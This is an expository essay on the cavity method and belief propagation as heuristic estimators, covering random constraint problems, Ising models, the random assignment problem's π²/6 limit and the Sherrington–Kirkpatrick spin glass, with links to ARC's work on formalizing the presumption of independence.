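# The Cavity Method and Belief Propagation as Heuristic Estimators on Random Instances

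## Random instances and the assumption that neighbours are independent

The cavity method and belief propagation are closely related procedures for estimating properties of large systems of interacting variables. The variables might be the true-or-false entries of a logical formula, the magnetic moments of atoms in an alloy, or the bits of a message sent over a noisy channel. One may want to know how many assignments satisfy the formula, or what the alloy's lowest possible energy is. Computing the exact answer is usually infeasible, because the obvious method goes through every configuration and the number of configurations grows exponentially with the size of the system. Both procedures avoid this by removing one variable, assuming that its former neighbours are then statistically independent of each other, and calculating what follows when the variable is put back.

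The result is an estimate without a proof. Mathematicians have since proved many of these estimates exact, while others turned out wrong for reasons that are now fairly well understood. This record is relevant to a newer project at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, where researchers hope to estimate how a neural network behaves by reasoning from its weights under similar independence assumptions.

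### Hard problems and typical instances

3-SAT is the standard example of an intractable problem. An instance is a formula in n Boolean variables, built from clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check (Laumann, Moessner and colleagues, 2010, *Statistical mechanics of classical and quantum computational complexity*). Counting the solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and a formula with only 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments to go through.

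Optimisation problems can also be hard in the worst case. One example is choosing signs σᵢ = ±1 to maximise the sum of Aᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ for a given table of numbers Aᵢⱼ. In physics, this amounts to finding the lowest energy of a magnet with couplings Aᵢⱼ. Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, recalls a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fraction 1/(log n)ᶜ of the optimum on every input, for some constant c > 0.

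Results of this kind concern the worst possible input, which may be very unusual. The alternative is to study random instances, which are formulas, graphs or matrices drawn from a stated probability distribution. In random 3-SAT on n variables, one draws a number of clauses proportional to n, each uniformly at random, and the ratio of clauses to variables is called the clause density. Typical inputs can be far easier than the worst ones. A standard convex relaxation of the sign problem is guaranteed to reach only a constant over log n of the optimum on arbitrary matrices, but by Montanari's figures it reaches about 83% when the entries are independent Gaussian numbers. Randomness also makes the estimation question more precise, because the optimum per variable is nearly the same for almost every large instance, and one can ask whether a given method finds that number.

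### The partition function and its two averages

A factor graph records which variables interact. It has one node for each variable and one for each constraint or interaction, and an edge joins a variable to every constraint in which it appears. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₃ or x₄ or x₅).

Its factor graph has five variable nodes and two clause nodes, and the clauses share only x₃. Each factor assigns a non-negative weight to the values of its variables. The weight of a complete configuration is the product of its factor weights, and the partition function Z is the sum of these products over all configurations. If each clause has weight 1 when satisfied and 0 when violated, Z is the number of solutions.

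In physics the weights come from an energy H. At temperature T, a configuration has probability proportional to exp(−H/T) (Moore, 2017, *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection*). In the Ising model, the simplest model of a magnet, each variable is a spin with value +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins contribute a lower energy when they agree. The partition function Z can also be used to find the lowest energy, because the lowest-energy configurations dominate the sum as the temperature falls. For n spins, log Z gives the lowest energy per spin with an error of at most T log 2.

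Z grows exponentially with n, so the natural quantity to estimate is its growth rate (1/n) log Z, the free energy density. Physicists often multiply it by minus the temperature. Dembo and Montanari (2009), in *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs*, omit this factor and call (1/n) log Z the free entropy density.

The growth rate of Z on random instances can be quenched or annealed. The quenched rate takes the logarithm of Z for each instance and then averages, so it describes a typical or given instance. The annealed rate averages Z over instances first and then takes the logarithm. Suppose that each of n variables has four possible values, and that for each variable a fair coin decides whether a constraint fixes it to a single value or leaves it free. In a typical instance about half the variables stay free, so Z is about 4ⁿᐟ² = 2ⁿ, but the average of Z is ((1 + 4)/2)ⁿ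 = 2.5ⁿ. At n = 100 the average is about five billion times the typical value. Nearly all of that average comes from instances in which roughly 80 variables stay free, and fewer than one instance in a billion has that many. The annealed rate is still useful as an upper bound, because by Markov's inequality the typical growth rate cannot exceed it.

### From one removed variable to belief propagation

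The two-clause formula has 32 assignments. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so if the clauses were independent, the expected count would be 32 × (7/8)² = 24.5. The true count is 24 because the clauses share x₃. An assignment that satisfies the first clause is a little more likely to have x₃ true, which makes the second clause harder to satisfy. Once the value of x₃ is fixed, the clauses are independent, so the exact count can be found by treating each value separately. If x₃ is true, the first clause holds for all 4 settings of x₁ and x₂, and the second holds for the 3 settings in which x₄ or x₅ is true, which gives 12 assignments. If x₃ is false, the clauses swap roles, which gives another 12.

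Belief propagation (BP) applies this step everywhere at once. The equations are simplest when every interaction joins two variables, so that the factor graph reduces to an ordinary graph with a weight ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) on each edge. Let the graph be a tree, that is, a connected graph without cycles, and remove vertex i with its edges. The tree falls into separate branches, one per neighbour of i, and with no interaction left between the branches the neighbours are exactly independent. Write mₖᵢ(xₖ) for the distribution of neighbour k in the system without i. This is the message from k to i, which physicists call a cavity marginal. Now put i back. Its distribution is

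P(xᵢ) ∝ ∏ₖ Σ ψᵢₖ(xᵢ, xₖ) mₖᵢ(xₖ),

where the product runs over the neighbours k of i, the sum runs over the values of xₖ, and ∝ means equality up to normalisation. The messages themselves obey almost the same rule. To find the message from i to j, leave j out of the product:

mᵢⱼ(xᵢ) ∝ ∏ₖ Σ ψᵢₖ(xᵢ, xₖ) mₖᵢ(xₖ), with k running over the neighbours of i other than j.

On a tree, one can solve these equations from the leaves inward, and the solution is unique. BP applies them iteratively on any graph. It starts from arbitrary messages, recomputes every message from the others, and stops when they no longer change. When constraints involve more than two variables, variables send messages to constraints and constraints send messages back, but the iteration works the same way. In the two-clause formula, the first clause sends x₃ the message (4/7 true, 3/7 false) and the second sends (3/7 true, 4/7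 false). Their product gives true and false equal weight, which agrees with the count of 12 solutions for each value of x₃.

On a graph with cycles, the equations are no longer exact, and Dembo and Montanari identify two sources of error. Removing a vertex may leave its neighbours correlated through the rest of the graph, and removing an edge may do the same to its two endpoints. The derivation drops both error terms.

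The messages also yield an estimate of log Z, the Bethe free energy. For each vertex i let Vᵢ be the sum over xᵢ of the product in the formula for P(xᵢ), before normalisation. For each edge let Eᵢⱼ be the sum of ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) mᵢⱼ(xᵢ) mⱼᵢ(xⱼ) over both variables. The estimate is

log Z ≈ Σ log Vᵢ − Σ log Eᵢⱼ,

with the first sum over vertices and the second over edges. Vᵢ is the factor by which Z grows when vertex i and all its interactions join the system. Summed over all vertices, this counts every interaction twice, once from each end, and the edge terms take the surplus away. Dembo and Montanari prove the formula exact on trees by cutting the tree one edge at a time until only single vertices with their neighbours remain. They also show that any fixed point of BP is a stationary point of the Bethe free energy, so a small error in the messages causes only a second-order error in the estimate.

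Several people arrived at these equations separately. By Montanari's account, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls used such recursions in the 1930s for magnets with non-random interactions. In the 1980s, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Miguel Virasoro developed the cavity method for spin glasses, which are magnets with random couplings. Robert Gallager introduced the message-passing algorithm in the 1960s to decode error-correcting codes, and Judea Pearl rediscovered it in the 1980s for inference in networks of probabilistic statements. The communities became aware of their parallel work only between about 2000 and 2005.

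### A ring of spins

One can calculate the error of BP exactly on a single cycle, the smallest departure from a tree. An example is a ring of n Ising spins with no external field to favour +1 or −1, where each neighbouring pair has weight exp(b xᵢxⱼ) and b is the coupling strength.

Because a spin has two values, one number describes each message: the cavity field h, defined as half the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of +1 and −1. On the ring every spin passes on what it receives from one side only, and the BP equation becomes

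h′ = atanh(tanh(b) tanh(h)).

As tanh(b) is smaller than 1 in absolute value, each step shrinks the field, and the only fixed point is h = 0. All messages are uniform. Each vertex then contributes Vᵢ = 2cosh²(b), since each of its two neighbours supplies a factor cosh(b) for either value of xᵢ, and each edge contributes Eᵢⱼ = cosh(b). There are n of each, so

Z(BP) = (2cosh²(b))ⁿ / coshⁿ(b) = 2ⁿ coshⁿ(b).

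For the exact value, rewrite the weight of an edge as cosh(b) (1 + xᵢxⱼ tanh(b)), which holds because xᵢxⱼ is always ±1. Multiplying out the n brackets gives one term for every subset of the edges. If some spin touches exactly one edge of the subset, its two values cancel in the sum and the term vanishes. On a ring only the empty subset and the full ring escape this cancellation. The empty subset contributes 1 and the full ring contributes tanhⁿ(b), which leaves

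Z = 2ⁿ coshⁿ(b) (1 + tanhⁿ(b)).

At b = 0.5 the last factor is about 1.10 for a triangle and 1.0004 for a ring of ten. The triangle can be checked by hand. Its two aligned configurations have weight exp(1.5) each and the other six have weight exp(−0.5) each, so the total is 12.60, while BP gives 11.47.

The size of the error reflects a correlation that BP ignores. Along an open chain of such spins, the correlation between two spins r steps apart is tanhʳ(b). Removing one spin from the ring leaves its two neighbours at the ends of a chain with n − 2 links. BP treats them as independent, but their correlation is 0.46 in the triangle and 0.002 in the ring of ten. Correlation decays more slowly with distance when the coupling is stronger, and at b = 2 the correction factor for ten spins is 1.69. When b is negative, neighbouring spins tend to take opposite values. They cannot alternate all the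 way round a ring of odd length, so the error changes sign on these rings. For a triangle at b = −2, the exact Z is only about a tenth of the BP value.

Loose ends cancel quite generally. *Partition function loop series for a general graphical model* (Xiao and Zhou, 2011) expands Z around a fixed point of BP. The first term is the Bethe estimate, and only subgraphs without loose ends contribute corrections. In a ring, the only such subgraph is the ring itself. In a graph with many cycles, the number of such subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of independent cycles, so summing the series directly is not feasible, as *Discrete geometric analysis of message passing algorithm on graphs* (2010) points out.

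### Long loops and fading correlations

Large sparse random graphs have cycles, but mostly long ones. In a graph where each pair of n vertices is joined with probability c/n, a vertex has about c neighbours on average. The neighbourhood of a given vertex out to a fixed distance contains a bounded number of vertices on average, and each further pair among them is joined with probability c/n, so the chance of a cycle inside the neighbourhood falls as 1/n. The expected number of triangles in the whole graph is about c³/6 for any large n, which is 4.5 when c = 3. The shortest cycle through a typical vertex has length roughly log n / log c, or around 13 for c = 3 and a million vertices. Mathematicians call such graphs locally tree-like. The factor graph of a random formula at fixed clause density has the same property.

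Long cycles don't undermine the independence assumption if correlations die out along them. When interactions are weak or the temperature is high, as Moore notes for magnets, correlations decay exponentially with distance. But in a tree-like graph the number of vertices at distance r also grows exponentially, and many weak influences can add up to a strong one. For spins on a random graph where every vertex has exactly three neighbours, with positive coupling b and no field, each step outward doubles the number of spins and multiplies the correlation by tanh(b). Their combined influence therefore grows with distance once 2 tanh(b) exceeds 1, which happens at b of about 0.55.

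Above that value BP has more than one fixed point. Uniform messages, h = 0, still satisfy the equations, but so do two solutions in which all messages lean up or all lean down. At b = 1 the uniform fixed point gives a free energy density of 1.344, which is too low. There are 1.5 edges per spin, so the single configuration with all spins up has weight exp(1.5n), and the density must be at least 1.5. The leaning fixed points give the correct value, 1.503. Dembo and Montanari's survey explains that the Bethe value of the uniform solution is the growth rate of the annealed count of configurations with nearly equal numbers of ups and downs, which at strong coupling are a vanishing share of the total.

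The independence assumption therefore failed even though the local structure of the graph did not change as b crossed the threshold. In the full system, a distant spin that points up is evidence that the whole magnet points up, and therefore that nearby spins do too. Within the mostly-up configurations alone, correlations again fade with distance and the BP equations hold. Physicists use the term replica symmetry for the assumption that one set of messages describes the system. Replica symmetry breaking extends this approach to systems whose configurations split into many clusters without labels as obvious as up or down.

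The Bethe estimate has been proved correct for some models under suitable decay conditions. In *Ising models on locally tree-like graphs*, Dembo and Montanari (2008) proved it for Ising models with positive couplings, at every positive temperature and external field, on any sequence of graphs that converges locally to a tree. *Factor models on locally tree-like graphs* (2011) extended the result to the Potts model, in which a spin has more than two values, in regimes with a unique solution. It also covered independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edge between them, at low fugacity, meaning a small weight for each vertex in the set. Neither paper lists random 3-SAT among its applications. Clauses in 3-SAT can favour opposite values of the same variable, and the problem lacks the monotonicity that makes the Ising model with positive couplings tractable.

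### One instance or a whole ensemble

On the three-neighbour graph every vertex looks the same, and one number h describes all the messages. Usually the number of neighbours or the strength of the couplings varies across the graph, and so do the messages. The BP equations can then be used in two ways.

BP can be run on a single instance, meaning a particular graph with particular weights. It outputs a message for each direction of each edge, an approximate distribution for every variable and an estimate of log Z. When degrees stay bounded, one sweep through the messages takes time proportional to the number of edges. A decoder works this way because the receiver wants the bits of the particular transmission that arrived. However, BP is not guaranteed to converge on a graph with cycles.

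The cavity method, in its original use, does not take an instance at all. Pick a random edge of a random graph and ask for the probability distribution of the message on it. In a large graph with average degree c, the sender has a random number D of other neighbours, with a Poisson distribution of mean c. Their messages are approximately independent draws from the very distribution one is looking for. For Ising spins without a field, this distribution must therefore reproduce itself under

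h = atanh(tanh(b₁) tanh(h₁)) + … + atanh(tanh(b_D) tanh(h_D)),

where the couplings b₁, …, b_D are fresh random draws. Equality here means that both sides have the same distribution. One solves for that distribution, often numerically with a large pool of sample fields, and averages the vertex and edge terms of the Bethe formula over it. The outcome is a single prediction for the free energy density as n goes to infinity. *Factor models on locally tree-like graphs* describes the same prediction as an average over the infinite random tree that the graphs resemble around a random vertex.

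Montanari remarks that physicists had long known recursions of this form but never regarded them as algorithms, because they were interested in average properties. This matters for judging the evidence, since an ensemble prediction can be exact even when BP fails to converge on individual instances. Ensemble predictions also require a known distribution of instances, so an estimate for a single object that wasn't drawn from one has to rely on that object's structure.

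### The presumption of independence

People often make estimates of this kind outside physics too, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) tries to describe what they have in common. Its central rule, the presumption of independence, is to estimate E[XY] by E[X]E[Y] by default, when nothing is known about how X and Y are related. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so by default one expects about N/(ln N)² twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2. This estimate can be revised when one notices a relation between the two numbers. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together with all other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. For pairs x and x + 1, the default gives the same count, but one of the two numbers is always even,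 so the only such pair of primes is 2 and 3.

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" defines a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formal expression for a quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. New arguments may change the guess. Unlike a proof checker, the program never abstains. The paper cites Mézard and Zecchina's 2002 work on random satisfiability, which uses the cavity method, as an example of heuristic argument. It also proposes six properties that a good estimator should have, and reports that no known estimator has all six.

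As an estimator of Z, BP satisfies two of the properties. Constants factor out of the estimate, so multiplying one weight by a known number multiplies the estimate by the same number. BP also satisfies the presumption of independence, because its estimate for two formulas together is the product of their separate estimates when they share no variables.

BP refines the bare presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues quote the mathematician Terence Tao's suggestion that, when some correlation is obvious, events should be treated as independent conditional on whatever causes it. BP treats the branches around a variable this way. An example from their paper shows why this matters. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, where X and Y have covariance 0.9, Y and Z have covariance 0.9, and the covariance of X and Z is unknown. Setting the unknown covariance to 0 gives X − 2Y + Z a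 variance of −1.2, which is impossible. If X and Z are instead related only through Y, their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the variance is 0.42. This is the same multiplication along a path as in the chain of spins. When the known covariances form a tree, filling the gaps this way takes only linear time.

An estimator should be linear, meaning that its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the parts, but BP is not. In the triangle of spins at b = 0.5, Z is the sum over configurations with the first spin up plus the sum over those with it down. Fixing that spin cuts the ring open and makes BP exact, so BP gives 6.30 for each half, or 12.60 in total. BP gives 11.47 when applied to the whole sum.

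BP also lacks the property that the paper calls respect for proofs. If a proof shows that a quantity is non-negative, some argument should make the estimate non-negative too. The magnet at b = 1 is a counterexample, because a one-line proof shows that Z is at least exp(1.5n), but BP started from uniform messages stays at exp(1.344n) and cannot take the proof into account. The two remaining properties are that irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate and that repeating or reordering arguments should make no difference. Both hold only trivially, because BP accepts no arguments.

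This last point is the main gap between BP and what Christiano and colleagues want. Someone who notices that two neighbours of a variable are correlated can't give BP that observation directly, but can change the factor graph before running it. In the triangle, merging two of the spins into a single variable with four values leaves two vertices and one edge. This graph is a tree, so BP returns the exact 12.60. The computation required grows quickly with the number of spins merged, since merging g spins produces a variable with 2ᵍ values.

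Another approach uses the loop series, where a list of cycles can serve as the arguments. Each cycle adds its own term to the Bethe estimate, and storing the list as a set makes order and repetition irrelevant. *Loop corrections for approximate inference* contrasts this treatment, which accounts for a subset of loops exactly, with its own method, which accounts for all loops approximately. Both need more computation than plain BP, and the loop series also requires the user to find the few cycles, among exponentially many, that contribute most of the correction.

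## A full calculation for the random assignment problem

For the random assignment problem, the plain independence assumption gives the right answer for large systems, and the calculation is short enough to follow line by line. There are n workers and n jobs, and giving job j to worker i costs cᵢⱼ. An assignment gives every worker one job and every job one worker, and the aim is to find the assignment with the lowest total cost. In the random version, the n² costs are independent exponential variables with mean 1, and we want the limit of the expected minimum total cost as n grows.

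When n = 2, there are two possible assignments. The total cost of each is a sum of two independent exponentials, which exceeds t with probability (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ. The expected minimum is therefore the integral of (1 + t)²e⁻²ᵗ, which is 1.25. This method does not work for three workers, because the six possible assignments share entries of the table and their totals are no longer independent.

Mathematicians lowered the upper bound on the limit from 3 to 2 and then to 1.94, and raised the lower bound to 1.51, as Mordant (2026) recounts in *A central limit theorem for the random assignment problem*. In the 1980s, Mézard and Parisi predicted that the limit is π²/6, about 1.645. They used the replica method, which computes the average of Zᵏ for whole numbers k and extrapolates to k = 0 to obtain the average of log Z. They also assumed replica symmetry, as *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in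 High Dimensions* (2026) explains. The cavity method gives the same number more directly.

### The cavity calculation

Only the small entries of the cost table matter, because each worker has n jobs to choose from. Multiplying every cost by n makes a given worker's lowest cost 1 on average. For large n, the worker's rescaled costs, in increasing order, approach a Poisson process of rate 1, which is a random set of points on the half-line with an average of one point per unit of length and independent numbers of points in separate intervals. The original total cost equals the average rescaled cost per worker.

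Every worker is connected to every job, so the full graph has many short cycles. But if we keep only the edges with rescaled cost below a constant c, each edge remains with probability about c/n, and the resulting graph is locally tree-like. The calculation therefore treats the surroundings of a vertex as a tree, in which the costs ξ₁, ξ₂, … of the edges from a vertex to its children form a Poisson process.

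Take a vertex v and cut the edge to its parent. Let X be the lowest cost of matching everything in v's branch, minus the lowest cost when v is absent. If v takes child i as its partner, this adds ξᵢ to the cost, but child i no longer needs a partner in its own branch, which saves Xᵢ. The best choice gives

X = min over i of (ξᵢ − Xᵢ). (independence presumed)

The calculation presumes that the Xᵢ are independent of each other and of the costs ξᵢ, and that each Xᵢ has the same distribution as X. The independence holds on a tree, where the branches share no vertices, but in an actual table all the branches eventually run through the same 2n workers and jobs.

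Let G(x) be the probability that X exceeds x. This happens when no child has ξᵢ − Xᵢ at or below x. A child at cost z falls below this level with probability G(z − x), so the number of such children has a Poisson distribution whose mean is the integral of G(z − x) over all positive z. Substituting u = z − x, the probability that there are none is

G(x) = exp(−∫ G(u) du), with u running from −x to infinity. (independence presumed)

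Differentiating both sides gives

G′(x) = −G(x) G(−x).

The right-hand side stays the same when x changes sign, so G(x) + G(−x) is constant. The constant is 1, because G falls from 1 to 0 along the line. The equation becomes G′ = −G(1 − G) with G(0) = 1/2, and its solution is

G(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ).

This is the logistic distribution, which has mean 0 and variance π²/3.

It remains to decide which edges the optimal assignment uses. Consider an edge of rescaled cost w, and let X and X′ be the values at its two ends, each calculated without that edge. Finding other partners for both ends costs X + X′, so the optimum uses the edge exactly when w is smaller than this sum:

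P(edge of cost w is in the optimum) = P(X + X′ > w). (independence presumed)

Here X and X′ are presumed independent of each other and of w. A worker has one edge per unit of cost on average, so the expected cost per worker is the integral of w P(X + X′ > w) over positive w. That integral is half the expected value of (X + X′)², counting only positive sums. By symmetry this is a quarter of the full expectation:

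¼ E[(X + X′)²] = ¼ (π²/3 + π²/3 + 2E[XX′]) = π²/6. (independence presumed)

The last step replaces E[XX′] by E[X]E[X′], which is zero. This is the presumption of independence in its simplest form.

The same formulas give more than the total cost. Integrating P(X + X′ > w) without the factor w gives exactly 1, because each worker has one job. At w = 0 the probability is 1/2, so the optimal assignment omits a zero-cost pairing half the time, because using it would force costlier choices elsewhere. As the number of workers grows, the fraction who get their k-th cheapest job approaches 2⁻ᵏ, so half get their cheapest and a quarter get their second cheapest.

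### Aldous's proof

*The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem* (Aldous, 2000) proved the limit π²/6 and these finer predictions. The ζ(2) in the title is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which equals π²/6. The proof replaces the n × n table with the Poisson-weighted infinite tree, in which every vertex has infinitely many children and the costs of the edges to them form a Poisson process of rate 1. Aldous had shown earlier that the expected minimum converges to the lowest average cost among matchings on this tree that satisfy a symmetry condition.

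A greedy matching shows why the condition is necessary. It pairs the root with its cheapest child, then moves down the tree, pairing each vertex that is still free with its own cheapest child. Its edges cost 1 on average, well below 1.645. No large table allows an average this low, because several workers may have the same cheapest job. The greedy rule avoids such conflicts only by giving priority to vertices near the root, and a table has no root. Aldous therefore admits only matchings that follow the same rule whichever vertex serves as the root.

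X also needs a different definition, because on an infinite tree it is the difference of two infinite costs. Aldous instead puts independent logistic variables on the edges at depth h and applies the recursion inward to the root. Because the recursion preserves the logistic distribution, the values near the root have the same joint distribution for every large h, so he can let h go to infinity. The edges with w < X + X′ then form a matching, and the integral above gives its average cost exactly, since the independence assumption holds on this tree.

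To prove this matching optimal, Aldous compares it with any other that satisfies the symmetry condition. Where the two disagree at the root, the other matching's cost minus this one's is a non-negative term plus the difference between two values of X at different places on the tree. By symmetry the two values have the same distribution, so they cancel on average and the other matching can't have a lower average cost.

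This argument does not settle whether the variables at depth h still influence the root when h is very large. Aldous did not need to know, and suspected that they do. In fact their influence vanishes, as Bandyopadhyay proved in *Bivariate Uniqueness and Endogeny for the Logistic Recursive Distributional Equation*, a result that goes back to a technical report of 2002. The proof runs the recursion twice on the same edge costs, with different starting values far away, and calls the two results X and Y. Let g(x) be the probability that both exceed x. In the limit, g has to satisfy

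g(x) = G(x)² exp(∫ g(u) du), with u again running from −x to infinity,

and the only solution is g = G. The smaller of X and Y therefore has the same distribution as each of them separately, which is possible only if they are equal. The survey by Aldous and Bandyopadhyay (2005), *A survey of max-type recursive distributional equations*, calls this property endogeny: the edge costs alone determine the messages, with no extra randomness arriving from infinity.

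The theorem on π²/6 concerns only the optimum, which is the limit of zero temperature. Shkrob (2026), in *Free energy of the bipartite random assignment problem*, proved the corresponding formula for the partition function at every positive temperature. Each assignment now has weight exp(−λ × its rescaled cost), where λ is the inverse temperature. The recursion becomes

H = 1 / Σ exp(−λξᵢ) Hᵢ,

where H is the ratio between the partition function without a vertex and the one with it. Shkrob shows that this recursion has exactly one solution for each λ, and that (1/n) log Z converges to the Bethe formula. Writing H = exp(λX) and letting λ go to infinity recovers the recursion for X. Aldous had written down the finite-temperature recursion in 2000, but a proof at every temperature took until November 2026.

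### The error at finite n

For exponential costs the expected minimum is known exactly at every n. Parisi conjectured in 1998 that it equals

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n².

Linusson and Wästlund proved this in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem*, and Nair, Prabhakar and Sharma found an independent proof at about the same time. The formula gives 1.25 for n = 2, which matches the hand calculation. For n = 10 it gives 1.550, so the cavity value of 1.645 is 6% too high. For n = 100 it gives 1.635, and the error falls to 0.6%. The absolute error is close to 1/n.

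The limit depends on the cost distribution only through its density at zero, so costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 also give π²/6. The correction depends on the rest of the distribution too. For uniform costs, the replica formulas in Caracciolo, D'Achille and colleagues (2017), *Finite size corrections in the random assignment problem*, give an error of about 3.4/n, or 2% at n = 100. Such corrections were harder to get right than the limit, and Mordant notes that Mézard and Parisi's original calculation of the leading correction contained mistakes, which Parisi and Ratiéville later fixed.

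For a single table, the random variation in the minimum is larger than either correction. Wästlund proved that with exponential costs the variance of the minimum is close to 1.77/n, and Mordant proved that with uniform costs the minimum is approximately normal with the same variance. At n = 100 the standard deviation is about 0.13, which is about thirteen times the cavity value's error for the average with exponential costs. The cavity value is thus a very good estimate of the average over tables and a fair estimate for one table of this size, though a better estimate for one table would have to use its entries.

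### Belief propagation on a given table

BP does read the entries. Its optimisation version, called max-product or min-sum, takes a maximum or minimum over a variable's values instead of a sum. For assignment, this gives the recursion for X, applied to the actual costs. Each vertex v sends each neighbour w the minimum of c(u, v) − m(u→v) over v's other neighbours u, where c(u, v) is the cost of the edge and m(u→v) is the last message from u to v. After some number of rounds, each vertex v picks the neighbour u with the smallest c(u, v) − m(u→v).

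Bayati, Shah and Sharma proved in *Maximum Weight Matching via Max-Product Belief Propagation* that BP finds the optimum on every table that has a unique one, random or not. The derivation of BP doesn't guarantee this, because the complete graph of workers and jobs is full of cycles of length four. BP needs at most 2nw*/ε rounds (rounded up), where w* is the largest entry in absolute value and ε is the gap between the best and second-best totals.

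Their proof uses the fact that k rounds of BP solve the problem exactly on a tree unrolled from the table, in which the same workers and jobs recur many times. Suppose the best matching on this tree gave the root the wrong partner. One could then follow a long path through the root that alternates between edges of that matching and copies of edges from the true optimum. When this path is mapped back onto the table, it splits into closed cycles and a short remainder. Switching to the true optimum along a cycle gains at least ε, since otherwise the table would have a second assignment whose total was less than ε from the best. If the tree is deep enough, these gains exceed any loss on the remainder, so the matching could not have been the best on the tree.

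*Equivalence of LP Relaxation and Max-Product for Weighted Matching in General Graphs* (2007) gives a related theorem for graphs that need not split into workers and jobs. BP converges to the best matching whenever the linear-programming relaxation is tight, meaning that allowing fractions of edges doesn't improve the optimum. The relaxation is always tight for workers and jobs. It is not tight on a triangle whose edges all have weight 1, because taking half of each edge gives a total of 1.5, while a matching can contain only one edge. For matching, the presence of short cycles therefore does little to predict whether BP will succeed.

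The worst-case bound overestimates the number of rounds needed for random tables. It grows like n², and each round takes about n² operations, for a total of n⁴. Salez and Shah (2009), in *Belief propagation*, proved that for any tolerated fraction of wrong decisions, a fixed number of rounds is enough, however large the table is. The total work is then proportional to n², the time needed just to read the costs, whereas the best general algorithm takes about n³ steps. Their theorem covers exponential and uniform costs. A few workers may choose the same job, but repairing these conflicts takes little extra computation.

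The proof transfers BP to the infinite tree and uses Bandyopadhyay's result that the influence of values there fades with distance. The messages can keep oscillating, approaching the correct values plus a constant in even rounds and minus the same constant in odd rounds. The choices still converge because the constant shifts all of a vertex's options equally.

### Why the assumption held

Only one distribution for X solves the recursion, so the calculation required no choice between solutions, unlike the one for the magnet at strong coupling. Correlations also decay with distance along the tree of low-cost edges, so changing a distant entry in the table rarely alters a given worker's job. A unique distribution alone would not guarantee this decay, so Bandyopadhyay had to study two runs of the recursion together.

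Aldous also proved that any assignment that gives a fixed fraction of the workers a different job from the optimal one has a higher cost on average, by an amount per worker (in rescaled costs) that does not shrink as n grows. Many assignments are within a small margin of the optimum, but they agree with it for most workers. Physicists had studied the assignment problem as a toy model of spin glasses, and Aldous pointed out that it lacks a feature they expected spin glasses to have, which is low-energy states that differ widely from one another.

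## The failed and repaired prediction for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model has many low-energy states that differ widely. The plain cavity calculation gives wrong numbers for it at low temperature, and one can tell they are wrong without knowing the correct values. Physicists took about four years to correct the calculation, and mathematicians did not prove the corrected formula until 2006.

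David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed the model in *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975). It has n spins σᵢ = ±1, and every pair of spins has a coupling Aᵢⱼ, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. A configuration has the value

H(σ) = Σ Aᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, summed over all pairs,

and the weight exp(βH(σ)), where β is the inverse temperature. The physical energy is −H, so a ground state is a configuration that maximises H. The aim is to estimate the free energy density (1/n) log Z and the maximum of H/n for large n.

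### Weak couplings instead of long loops

Any three spins in this model form a triangle, so no part of the graph looks like a tree. In the assignment problem, discarding the expensive edges left a sparse graph, but here no couplings are large enough for the rest to be discarded. Independence is still plausible because a typical coupling is only about 1/√n in size, so no spin has much direct influence on any other.

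With spin i removed, let S = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼσⱼ be the field that the other spins would exert on it. Let mⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the mean of σⱼ in the system without i, and Cⱼₖ the covariance of σⱼ and σₖ there. The variance of S is the sum of AᵢⱼAᵢₖCⱼₖ over all j and k. The terms with j = k add up to 1 − q, where q is the average squared mean of a spin. The other roughly n² terms have random signs, because the couplings of spin i are independent of the system without it. If a typical covariance is of order 1/√n, these terms add up to something of order 1/√n, which vanishes in the limit. The calculation therefore assumes a weak form of independence, in which the average squared covariance vanishes as n grows.

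S is then approximately Gaussian. Averaging exp(βσᵢS) over its fluctuations produces the same factor exp(β²(1 − q)/2) for both values of σᵢ, which cancels, and the mean of spin i is

mᵢ = tanh(β Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ mⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾). (independence presumed)

This is the BP equation for weak couplings, with one message for each ordered pair of spins.

In 1977 David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer found equations, now called the TAP equations, that involve only the n ordinary means mᵢ. To get from the messages to these means, one has to know how much spin i affects the others. Putting i back exerts an extra field βAᵢⱼmᵢ on spin j, which shifts the mean of j by βAᵢⱼmᵢ(1 − mⱼ²). Each shift is only of order 1/√n. But its effect on spin i carries the factor Aᵢⱼ a second time, and because Aᵢⱼ² is never negative, the n effects add up instead of cancelling. Their sum is β(1 − q)mᵢ. Subtracting it gives

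mᵢ = tanh(β Σⱼ Aᵢⱼmⱼ − β²(1 − q)mᵢ).

Physicists call the last term the Onsager reaction term. It removes the influence that spin i would otherwise have on itself through its neighbours.

The same correction appears in approximate message passing (AMP), a version of BP for dense matrices. For the SK model, AMP applies tanh(βx) to each entry of a vector, multiplies the result by the matrix of couplings and subtracts a reaction term built from the previous step. Its fixed points solve the TAP equations. Montanari cites a theorem that, after any fixed number of steps, the entries of the vector follow a Gaussian distribution in the limit of large n, with a variance computable from that of the previous step. This holds at every temperature, whether or not the iteration converges. *Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) notes that the number of TAP solutions grows exponentially with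 n at low temperature, so the iteration has too many points it could converge to.

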